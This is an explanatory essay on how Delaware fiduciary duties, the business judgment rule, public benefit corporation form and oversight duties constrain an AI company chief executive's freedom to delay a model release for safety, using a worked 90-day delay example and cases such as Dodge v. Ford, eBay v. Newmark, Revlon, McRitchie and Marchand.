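# Fiduciary duties and corporate form as limits on an AI chief executive's safety discretion

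## Who may decide to slow down, and to whom the decision is owed

When an artificial intelligence company finishes a new model, it can release the model at once or hold it back while staff test it and repair its safeguards. Holding it back costs money, most of which belongs to other people, since a chief executive usually owns only part of the business. American company law limits what a chief executive may do with other people's money by imposing fiduciary duties, the legal duties of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. The limits also depend on corporate form, which includes the kind of legal entity the founders chose and the purposes and voting rights they wrote into its founding document.

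The leading AI companies have chosen different corporate forms, which give a chief executive different amounts of freedom to give up profit for safety. Alphabet, which owns Google, is an ordinary business corporation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit, later ran a business with capped investor returns under that nonprofit's control, and moved the business into a PBC in October 2025.

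Company law in the United States is mostly state law. The law of the state where a company incorporates governs the relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever its offices are. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and Meta in Menlo Park, but both incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies do. Delaware judges would decide a dispute over their directors' duties under Delaware law.

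### The chain of authority

Shareholders elect directors, who together, as the board, manage the company and appoint its officers, including the chief executive. The chief executive acts within the authority the board delegates. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*), the board manages the company's business or directs others in managing it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

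Shareholders cannot decide when a model ships. According to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, the board alone is responsible for management, and every American state has an equivalent of section 141. An investor with 30% of the votes who wants a model released can complain to the chief executive but cannot order the release. The investor can also vote for other directors, sue, or sell their shares.

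The power to remove directors is stronger than the power to elect them, because shareholders do not have to wait for a director's term to end. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. But if directors serve staggered terms, with only some standing for election each year, shareholders can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board through such a class.

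The statute does not list a chief executive's powers. Under section 142, the bylaws (a company's internal rules) or a board resolution set each officer's title and duties, and the bylaws or the board also determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. Whether a chief executive may hold back a model without board approval therefore depends on the company. A board may leave all product decisions to the chief executive, keep control over the release of the company's most capable models, or give that decision to a committee of directors, which under section 141(c) can exercise nearly all of the board's powers. A chief executive who delays a release within the delegated authority acts for the company, but the board can reverse the decision immediately. The board can also order a delay that the chief executive opposes.

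The charter, or certificate of incorporation, takes precedence over the bylaws. It can state the company's purpose, fix the rights of each class of shares, and give some directors more votes than others. Section 141(a) also allows it to move powers from the board to someone else. Most of the unusual structures at AI companies depend on this freedom to set terms in the charter.

Changing a charter ordinarily requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. On October 19, 2026, Meta's board approved a new charter creating a class of non-voting shares, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), and shareholders with enough votes approved it the next day without a meeting. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) identifies those shareholders as seven Chan Zuckerberg entities with about 56.1% of the votes.

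Lawyers call a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg is one at Meta, where he is also chairman and chief executive, so the board supervises an officer who can replace it. Elon Musk is in the same position as chief executive of SpaceX, which acquired his AI company xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that he held 85.1% of the votes before the company sold shares to the public.

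### Care, loyalty and the courts

Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, an account of the law on the state's website. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same duties. In an ordinary corporation, directors and officers owe no fiduciary duties to anyone else, including a model's users and the people a catastrophe would kill. Directors may consider such people when doing so also serves the company, but outsiders cannot sue directors for neglecting a fiduciary duty to them.

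The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves of what is material and read critically what management gives them. A court reviewing their care looks at how long they had, what they read, how hard they questioned it and whether they took expert advice. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on a report from the company's own staff, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. A written assessment by the safety team is therefore useful to a board weighing a delay, both as evidence of danger and as legal protection.

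The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and not to put a personal motive first. A chief executive who held a large stake in a competitor and delayed a model so that the competitor could catch up would breach this duty, however strong the safety case for waiting. The duty also includes obedience to law, so a director may not have the company break a statute because the violation would be profitable.

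Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces the rule to section 141(a) because the statute entrusts management to the board, and a judge who substituted a better decision would be managing the company. If a majority of the directors have a conflicting interest, the presumption may no longer apply, and they will generally have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company. The law is less settled on how far the rule protects an officer who acts without the board, which is one reason for a chief executive to bring a costly delay to the directors even when the bylaws do not require it.

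Suppose a shareholder thinks the directors wasted $4 billion by waiting. The company suffered the loss, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Because directors seldom sue themselves, Delaware law allows a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or persuade the court that asking would have been futile because too many directors could not judge the request impartially. Any damages go to the company, so an investor with 1% of the shares who won back the whole $4 billion would gain about $40 million, and only through the value of those shares.

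Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows exculpation, a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless but loyal decisions. Since 2022 such a clause can also protect senior officers, though not in derivative suits, and it cannot excuse disloyalty by directors or officers.

### Permission, prohibition, obligation and dismissal

The statement "the chief executive has to put profit first" combines four questions, and their answers can differ within one company. People who argue about AI companies often treat it as a single claim.

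What a chief executive may do depends as much on the reasons as on the act. Delaying to avoid a scandal that would drive away customers clearly serves shareholders, but delaying to protect strangers at a net loss to shareholders needs another justification. Whether the law accepts one depends largely on the corporate form.

Delaware law sets a higher standard for directors than its courts enforce. Fewer acts are therefore forbidden than it seems, if "forbidden" means that a court would stop the act or award damages for it. Directors should act with reasonable diligence, but as *The Delaware Way* explains, courts typically step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. Exculpation then removes most of the damages, so a leader can fall short of a duty and face no penalty.

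A chief executive may be free to delay a release without having a duty to. A court would punish some delays and the law compels others, but in a wide range of cases releasing and waiting are both lawful. The outcome then depends on who holds the office and what that person believes.

A board can remove a chief executive who has breached no duty. *The Delaware Way* lists the hiring and firing of executives among the business decisions that the business judgment rule protects. If a chief executive announces a 90-day delay in good faith and after careful study, a court would throw out a suit over it. But the board could appoint a successor on the tenth day who releases the model on the eleventh, even though the law permitted the full delay. A founder with most of the votes is in nearly the opposite position, since other shareholders can sue the founder but cannot vote the founder out.

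### The 90-day delay

A hypothetical case helps compare the legal forms. A company worth $500 billion has a new model ready. Waiting 90 days would cost it $4 billion but would remove a probability *p* of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, including the loss of the company.

Take the shareholders first, and count them only as owners of this company. If the company waits, they hold something worth 500 − 4 = $496 billion. If it releases at once, they hold $500 billion with probability 1 − *p* and nothing with probability *p*, which is worth 500 × (1 − *p*) on average. Waiting is better for them when

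496 > 500 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 4/500 = 0.8%.

That calculation excludes the $10 trillion because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose the value of their shares, but the company's victims cannot recover the rest from them. Their threshold would still be 0.8% if the catastrophe were twenty times as bad.

Counting losses to everyone, including shareholders, the company gives up $4 billion by waiting and avoids an average loss of *p* × $10,000 billion, so waiting is better when *p* > 4/10,000 = 0.04%.

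| Probability *p* of catastrophe | Average loss avoided, shareholders | Average loss avoided, everyone | Does a $4 billion delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | For neither |
| 0.2% | $1 billion | $20 billion | For everyone together, not for shareholders |
| 1% | $5 billion | $100 billion | For both |

A careful altruist and a careful investor would both release the model if the risk were below 0.04%, and both would wait if it were above 0.8%. Between those figures, profit and safety conflict, so the company's legal form matters. At a risk of 0.2%, delay leaves shareholders $3 billion worse off on average and the world as a whole $16 billion better off.

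The upper threshold is twenty times the lower one because the total harm is twenty times the company's value. A more valuable company has more to lose, which narrows the gap. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. At that value, a $4 billion delay would benefit shareholders above a threshold of about 0.41%, though a larger company would probably also lose more than $4 billion by waiting.

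The example simplifies a good deal. It treats the cost as certain and as the whole cost to society, although customers would also lose by waiting and competitors would pick up some of the lost sales. It assumes that 90 days of testing would remove all of the danger. If testing removed only half, both thresholds would double, to 1.6% and 0.08%. It also assumes that no rival releases first. A rival with a similar model could cause the same catastrophe in the meantime and take customers as well, so the delay would reduce the danger less and be more expensive.

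Assuming a single decision-maker leaves out disagreement about *p*, which matters more legally. Nobody can estimate *p* from a record of past catastrophes, and honest people inside one company may differ about it by a factor of twenty or more. A chief executive who sincerely puts it at 1% can defend the delay as good for shareholders, and under the business judgment rule a court will not replace that estimate with its own. A director who puts it at 0.1% will think the same delay benefits outsiders at shareholders' expense. A clear legal conflict arises only when the decision-maker believes that *p* lies between the thresholds and openly delays for the sake of other people.

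### The companies and their legal forms

In late 2026, two of the main American AI developers are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, defines the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic (2026) announced that its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each closed on November 20, so its directors now owe their duties to public shareholders too. The OpenAI nonprofit controls OpenAI Group PBC, the Delaware company that runs OpenAI's business. OpenAI may also go public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement but had not decided on timing.

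The others are ordinary corporations, and not all are incorporated in Delaware. Alphabet is, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June 30. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026) for the year to June 30, and SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated June 3. Delaware court decisions may persuade judges in Washington and Texas but do not bind them.

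| Company | AI business | Legal form | State of incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Public benefit corporation | Delaware |
| OpenAI Group | ChatGPT and the GPT models | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control | Delaware |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind, Gemini | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Meta | Meta's AI models | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Ordinary corporation | Washington |
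| SpaceX | xAI, Grok | Ordinary corporation | Texas |

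## How much profit an ordinary Delaware corporation may give up

An ordinary Delaware corporation may give up a great deal of profit if its directors honestly believe that the company will be better off in the long run, but it may not pursue the welfare of outsiders for its own sake. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's disputes over company law, described the directors' duty in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) as maximizing the company's long-term value for the benefit of its shareholders.

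Delaware judges call that duty the standard of conduct. When somebody sues, they apply a test called the standard of review, which is usually more lenient. Much of a chief executive's freedom to slow down for safety comes from the difference between the two standards.

### How a court reviews a delay

Suppose the directors of the $500 billion company vote to hold the model back for 90 days, and a shareholder brings a derivative suit that gets past the requirement to ask the board to sue first. Under the business judgment rule, the court starts with a presumption in the directors' favor. In the Delaware case *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler listed the main ways to overcome that presumption. The shareholder can show that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, that they were not fully informed, or that they did not act in good faith.

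All of these would be hard to show. Directors who own shares lose money from the delay like other shareholders, and Delaware courts treat share ownership as a reason to trust directors' motives. To show a conflict of interest, the shareholder would need something like a majority of directors with large stakes in a competitor. A complaint that the directors were uninformed would fail if they had read the safety team's assessment, asked what the delay would cost and heard from the managers who opposed it, because the shareholder would have to prove gross negligence. Proving bad faith would take more than bad judgment, such as evidence that the directors knowingly pursued some aim other than the company's good or knowingly ignored a duty.

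If the shareholder proves none of this, the court will dismiss the suit as long as any rational business purpose could explain the delay, even if the judge thinks it was foolish. Courts dismiss many such cases on the written complaint, before any director testifies. If the shareholder overcomes the presumption, the directors must prove entire fairness.

A company can easily find a business purpose for a delay. People harmed by an unsafe model could sue the company. A public failure could drive away customers and lead regulators to restrict later models. Laster rejected the idea that loyalty to shareholders requires directors to ignore harm to the wider economy. Directors should consider such harm when deciding what will make the company more valuable over time, because a company that becomes a pariah cannot create lasting value for its owners.

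The example so far includes only the catastrophe, and adding these ordinary reasons changes the result. At a risk of 0.2%, waiting leaves shareholders $3 billion worse off on average. Suppose the directors also see a 5% chance that the untested model would cause a lesser accident, costing the company $60 billion in legal claims and lost customers, and think that 90 days of testing would prevent it. Preventing that accident is worth 5% × $60 billion = $3 billion on average, so the delay breaks even for shareholders. A plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that the 5% estimate was too high.

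Without benefits of this kind, the calculation does not justify waiting on shareholder grounds when *p* is below 0.8%. But a court would rarely examine the calculation. Under the business judgment rule, it would focus on the directors' process and motives, and directors need not estimate *p* at all.

The directors' own records are the greater danger to them. Shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. If the minutes record that the directors put the risk at 0.1%, expected no other benefit, and concluded that shareholders would be worse off, a plaintiff would have the evidence of bad faith that plaintiffs usually lack.

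### Waste and personal liability

A shareholder can also accuse directors of waste, which means giving away company assets for so little in return that no sensible businessperson could think the exchange fair. These claims almost never succeed. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a waste claim over the roughly $130 million in severance that Disney paid Michael Ovitz, who had been its president for 14 months. The court reasoned that Disney had promised the money in order to recruit Ovitz, which was a rational purpose even though the appointment went badly.

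A delay for testing is even further from waste, because the company keeps the model, learns more about its faults and repairs some of them. Even a $4 billion loss is not waste if the company gets something of value in return. A waste claim would be plausible only if the delay accomplished nothing, for example if the company held the model back for 90 days without testing it.

Even a shareholder who proves carelessness may recover nothing, because of exculpation. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. The decision exposed directors to ruinous damages for honest mistakes, so the legislature introduced exculpation in 1986 through section 102(b)(7). The protection differs for directors and officers.

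| Defendant and type of suit | Careless but loyal decision | Disloyal or bad-faith decision |
|---|---|---|
| Director, any suit by shareholders | No damages | Damages possible |
| Senior officer, shareholders suing for their own loss | No damages | Damages possible |
| Senior officer, derivative suit | Damages possible | Damages possible |

The last row matters most to a chief executive. A suit over the $4 billion cost of a delay would be derivative. If the chief executive ordered the delay alone and with gross carelessness, the charter offers no protection. If the board made the same decision just as carelessly, no director would owe damages for their vote, including the chief executive if they voted as a director. Delaware law does not let a company reimburse an officer for damages in a derivative suit, although insurance can cover them. That gives a chief executive a further reason to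 put a costly delay to the board.

Officers also have a duty that directors lack. Laster noted that officers are agents of the company and may have to carry out a board decision they disagree with. If the board votes to release a model, a chief executive who keeps delaying risks breaching that duty. The chief executive can argue, ask for another vote or resign.

Exculpation applies only to damages, so a court could still order directors to change course. This matters little in practice, because a 90-day delay would probably end before a trial, and a judge reluctant to second-guess a product decision would be even more reluctant to order a developer to release a model it considered unsafe.

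### Ford's dividends and craigslist's poison pill

Directors have lost in court when they stopped claiming to serve shareholders. The most famous example is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company and dominated its board, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. The company earned about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds.

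From 1911 to 1915 the company paid $41 million in special dividends. Henry Ford then decided to stop them and pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. He planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, enlarge the factory and build an iron smelter. He said the aim was to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Dodges sued to obtain a dividend and stop the expansion.

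The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not replace it with another. The judges accepted that a company could build a hospital for its workers, but distinguished this from a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense. They upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19.3 million, because the company could have paid for its whole expansion at once and still had nearly $30 million left.

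The judges refused to stop the expansion, though, and left the price cut in place. They wrote that the "judges are not business experts" and that nobody could be certain how the plan would turn out. On sales of 600,000 cars, the $80 cut gave up at least $48 million a year, about 80% of the previous year's profit. Holding back an AI model resembles the price cut more than the withheld dividend, because it is a decision about when and on what terms to sell a product, and it may pay off later.

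The Michigan decision does not bind Delaware judges, but Chandler applied a similar principle to craigslist, the classified-advertising website. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the company and charged for very few of its listings. eBay bought 28.4% of the shares in 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary of the case by the law firm Potter Anderson. eBay later competed with craigslist through its own classifieds site, Kijiji.

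In January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster responded by staggering the board's elections, which ended eBay's power to elect a director on its own. They also issued themselves new shares, which reduced eBay's stake to 24.9%, and adopted a rights plan, or poison pill. Under the plan, the company could issue many new shares almost free if eBay bought more stock or anyone else acquired 15%. This made it hard for eBay to sell its stake as a single block. Newmark and Buckmaster defended the plan as a way to stop a future owner from abandoning craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

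The court upheld the staggered elections and cancelled the other two measures. Because directors can use a pill to protect themselves against their own shareholders, Chandler applied a stricter test, enhanced scrutiny, which requires directors to prove that they acted for a proper purpose and that their response was reasonable. Newmark and Buckmaster did not show that craigslist's culture increased its profits, and Chandler found that they had meant to punish eBay for competing. He admired their wish to serve the public, but held that the for-profit corporate form obliged them to promote the company's value for its stockholders. They therefore could not defend the pill with a policy of openly declining to maximize the value of a company that had taken an outside investor's money.

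eBay did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for its listings. Chandler also wrote that, under the business judgment rule, judges would not question a rational belief that charity, higher wages or a particular corporate culture would eventually benefit shareholders. A 90-day delay would come under that lenient rule. A poison pill meant to stop a future owner from releasing models too early would come under the stricter one, and a board that defended the pill purely as protection for humanity would probably lose.

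### When the company is for sale

A board loses most of its freedom to consider other interests once it decides to sell the company for cash. The rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). Pantry Pride, which Ron Perelman controlled, had made a hostile bid for the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's board defended itself partly by exchanging 10 million of the company's shares for notes, a form of debt.

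Pantry Pride raised its offer several times, to $56.25 a share. The board instead agreed to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little for $57.25. Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes, whose market price had fallen. It also received terms that discouraged competing bids, including a right to buy some of Revlon's best assets.

The supreme court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by looking after the noteholders. A board may consider creditors, employees or customers if shareholders will receive some rationally related benefit. For example, treating creditors well can help a continuing business borrow later. Shareholders who are being cashed out get nothing from that, so the directors must get them the best price. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026), a law-firm guide, presents the rule as current law.

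Suppose the board of the example company puts it up for cash sale and receives two offers. One buyer will pay $500 billion and release the model at once, while the other will pay $496 billion and promises to wait 90 days. If the company were staying independent, the board could order the same delay itself, at the same $4 billion cost. In the sale, it would have to accept the $500 billion offer unless it had reason to doubt that the higher bidder could complete the purchase.

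### Shareholders who own the whole market

Many large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, and a catastrophe would damage those too. Suppose it destroyed the AI company and took $5 trillion off the value of the owners' other shares. The owners would then have $5.5 trillion at stake, and their break-even risk would fall from 0.8% to 4/5,500, or about 0.07%. At a risk of 0.2%, waiting would cost them $4 billion and save them $11 billion on average. These shareholders would want almost as much caution as the world as a whole, whose break-even risk is 0.04%.

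James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, asked the Court of Chancery to recognize a duty based on this kind of reasoning. He accused Meta's directors, and Zuckerberg as chief executive and controlling shareholder, of raising the company's profits in ways that harmed the economy and therefore harmed investors with diversified holdings. The complaint cited press reports that Meta's own research linked Instagram to mental health problems in teenagers, and that the company had not acted because young users were vital to its revenue. He also argued that the directors' large holdings of Meta shares gave them a conflict of interest, so they should have to prove that Meta's whole business model was fair.

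Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the particular company, not as owners of other companies, employees or members of the public. No Delaware court had stated this outright, so he inferred it from how courts had decided other disputes. Many of Revlon's noteholders were probably also shareholders, yet the supreme court did not let the directors count those people's gains on their notes. In merger cases, courts also examine closely whether the target's shareholders received enough, even though an investor who owned equal shares of the buyer and the target would not care about the price.

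A shareholder therefore cannot hold directors to the 0.07% threshold. If the directors released the model at a risk of 0.2%, the company would gain an average of $3 billion, and its owners' other investments would lose an average of $10 billion. Under *McRitchie*, that loss would not make the release a breach of duty.

It is less clear whether directors may choose to use the lower threshold. Laster allowed them to consider diversified investors' other interests as a way to increase the company's own value, which does not cover a delay that leaves the company worse off. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) described the result as unsurprising but criticized the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on what boards may do voluntarily. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon, whose work Laster discussed, had argued that the business judgment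 rule would protect directors who considered investors' whole portfolios when making decisions.

A company can settle the matter in advance in its charter. Laster suggested clauses that would direct the board to serve diversified investors, or forbid business that profits the company but harms the economy. Meta's charter had no such clause.

### Whether candor costs protection

A chief executive who tells the board that a delay will lose the company money but benefit humanity is in more legal danger than one who justifies the same delay by saying that an accident could ruin the company. In *McRitchie*, Meta's directors tried to rely on their exculpation clause, and Laster replied that it would not have helped them if the plaintiff had been right about their duties. Directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith, which exculpation does not cover. By the same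 reasoning, a leader who deliberately puts humanity ahead of shareholders could lose both the presumption of the business judgment rule and the protection against damages.

Henry Ford could have given commercial reasons for the company's decisions. Roe (2021) traced them to its business position, including a highly profitable monopoly and the need for a lot of cash to build the River Rouge factory. But Ford's testimony gave the court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. M. Todd Henderson, a law professor whom Kawaguchi quotes, ranked that testimony among the worst any corporate defendant has ever given.

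Admitting to goals other than profit still had limited legal consequences. Henry Ford lost the dispute over the dividend but kept the expansion and the lower prices. The court rescinded Newmark and Buckmaster's poison pill and share issue. In both cases, a minority shareholder complained about its own treatment as well as the profit the company was giving up.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court was even more tolerant. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team alleged that its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games because he was concerned for the neighborhood and believed baseball was a daytime sport. The judges dismissed the suit and supplied a business reason themselves, that a decline in the neighborhood might reduce attendance and the value of the ballpark. A Delaware judge could likewise supply a business reason for an AI company whose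 leader spoke only of benefiting humanity, but this would be difficult if the leader expressly denied any benefit to the company.

A leader who says less about their motive has no greater right to sacrifice shareholders' money, although the motive is harder to prove. Inventing a business reason would be worse than staying silent, because an officer who deceives the board breaches the duty of loyalty, and a public company that misleads investors may violate securities law.

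Most leaders can avoid the problem by saying that the delay protects the public and that a company that harmed the public would not prosper for long, if they believe both. But in an ordinary corporation, a leader who thinks shareholders will lose even after counting every indirect benefit cannot be fully candid about the reason for waiting without giving a plaintiff a case.

### Charitable gifts as a precedent

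Section 122(9) of Delaware's corporation statute empowers companies to make donations for the public welfare and for charitable, scientific or educational purposes. These gifts, which companies make openly, are the nearest precedent for deliberately sacrificing profit.

The leading case is *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969). Girard Henderson had a company he controlled, Alexander Dawson, give stock worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation for a camp for underprivileged boys. Another shareholder sued. The Court of Chancery asked whether the gift was reasonable, using the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, then 5% of income, as a guide. It upheld the gift, which was about 2.8% of the company's $19.1 million income for the year.

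The court also reasoned that such gifts benefit shareholders by helping justify large private holdings of wealth. That benefit is so general that almost any donation would bring it. Laster read the case more narrowly, as one where the directors rationally believed the gift would promote the company's value.

The tax limit on deductible gifts is now 10% of taxable income. By that guide, a company would need taxable income of $40 billion to give away $4 billion in a year, or about $145 billion to match the proportion in *Theodora*. A young AI company with no taxable income could not meet either figure. But a court would review a delay as a business decision rather than a donation, and would not apply a percentage test. The gift cases support a leader who wants to name a public benefit openly, but they involved modest sums and some expected return to the company.

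O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues applied this law to AI in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if the profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. They argued that directors of a Delaware corporation could probably make this promise lawfully because it could bring goodwill, improve relations with employees and reduce political pressure. Its expected cost at signing would also be low, since profits on that scale were unlikely.

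The argument about timing also applies to safety. Suppose that a year before a model is ready, the board adopts a policy of delaying any model that fails certain tests, and estimates a 10% chance that this one will fail. The expected cost is 10% × $4 billion = $400 million, and customers and regulators may trust the company more from the day it announces the policy. Directors could defend adopting this policy more easily than a decision to give up $4 billion once the model was finished. If the model then failed the tests, they could also argue that abandoning the policy would damage the company's credibility. Unlike the binding contract that O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind, an internal policy lasts only as long as the board wants to keep it.

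### The dispute over whether profit is the legal end

Scholars disagree about how to reconcile the courts' strict statements with their lenient results. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, takes the strict statements as the law. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), which Laster quotes at length, he argued that directors must make shareholder welfare their only end and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He wanted people to stop expecting restraint from companies built for profit and to pass stronger laws protecting workers, consumers and the environment. By 2021 he was more pessimistic about legislation, because companies use their political influence to weaken it, and he called for wider use of public benefit corporations.

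Lynn Stout, a law professor, thought the duty to maximize profit was largely a myth. In *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008), she argued that the famous sentence about stockholders' profit was unnecessary to the decision, which concerned a controlling shareholder's treatment of a minority. On this view, the business judgment rule lets directors of a public company pursue other goals, and *Revlon* is a narrow exception. This view became harder to defend after *eBay* and *McRitchie*, in which Delaware judges plainly restated the duty to shareholders.

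Einer Elhauge's argument in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) depends less on how one reads *Dodge*. Elhauge argued that managers have never had an enforceable duty to maximize profit, since any rule that protects honest business judgment must also protect some sacrifices of profit. Elhauge thought this was desirable because managers see the harm their companies do and feel social and moral pressure to limit it, while scattered shareholders feel very little of that pressure. Competition, investors and the threat of a takeover keep the sacrifices from growing too large.

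Strine and Elhauge would expect the same result in most lawsuits over a delay, but they disagree about a leader who expects shareholders to lose by it. Elhauge thinks the law gives the leader discretion to make that choice, while Strine thinks the choice breaches a duty that courts can seldom enforce. The difference matters to a chief executive who wants to obey the law as well as avoid its penalties, and to the board's lawyers. Delaware's recent opinions support Strine's account of the duty, but they also support Elhauge on how little it constrains product decisions, since neither *eBay* nor *McRitchie* penalized directors for giving up profit in the ordinary course of business.

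In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita doubted that corporate governance could keep the public safe. He thought traditional arrangements were poorly suited to companies whose products might endanger society, and that the profit motive would be hard to contain even under the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. The example supports his concern about ordinary corporations, because at a risk of 0.2% a board may lawfully release the model at once, even though doing so would cost the world $20 billion on average.

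## When the law requires caution: oversight duties and AI safety statutes

A board that releases a model at a 0.2% risk of catastrophe can lose the protection of the business judgment rule if it never tried to learn what its safety staff know, or if it knowingly broke a law. Delaware courts treat both as disloyalty, in ordinary corporations and in public benefit corporations. Since January 2026, state AI safety statutes have made knowing violations more likely, because they require large developers to follow their own published safety policies.

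### The duty to keep watch

The duty of oversight is also called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. He expected shareholders to win such claims very rarely, and called the theory behind them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (Ervine, *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty.

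Directors can breach the duty by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, for example by doing nothing about a red flag (a warning of illegality or of serious harm to the company). *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) explains that in either case the directors must have known that they were neglecting their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough. Exculpation therefore protects a director who sincerely tries to supervise but does it badly, though not one who knowingly stops supervising.

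Most oversight suits are derivative. A shareholder who has not asked the board to sue must therefore plead specific facts showing that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder must do this before questioning any witness and usually relies on minutes and reports obtained through a section 220 inspection, so many of these cases depend on what the directors wrote down.

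### Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a company that makes only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak made customers ill and killed some. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut its plants and ran so short of cash that it took money from a private-equity investor on terms that diluted its shareholders. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for receiving regular food-safety reports. The minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria.

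The directors answered that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, complied with government rules, and kept the board informed about operations. The trial court dismissed the suit as a complaint about how well the system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, because none of these measures showed that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety, which the court identified as one of the company's central compliance issues. Leo Strine, then chief justice, wrote that directors have wide discretion over the design of a system but must "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" to have one (quoted in Skadden, 2019). The ruling allowed the shareholder to gather evidence but did not find any director liable.

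Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the case against the directors to proceed, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers in the same opinion, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

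The two sides settled that November for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

The McDonald's case extended the duty to officers. Shareholders sued David Fairhurst over sexual harassment and misconduct at the company, where he ran human resources worldwide until he was dismissed for cause in 2019. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight similar to that of directors, the first such holding by a Delaware court, according to Covington's *For the First Time, a Delaware Court Holds That Corporate Officers Have* (2023). The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) connects this duty to the officers' position, since a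 board depends on the people who run the company day to day to pass information up. An officer's duty generally covers that officer's own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company.

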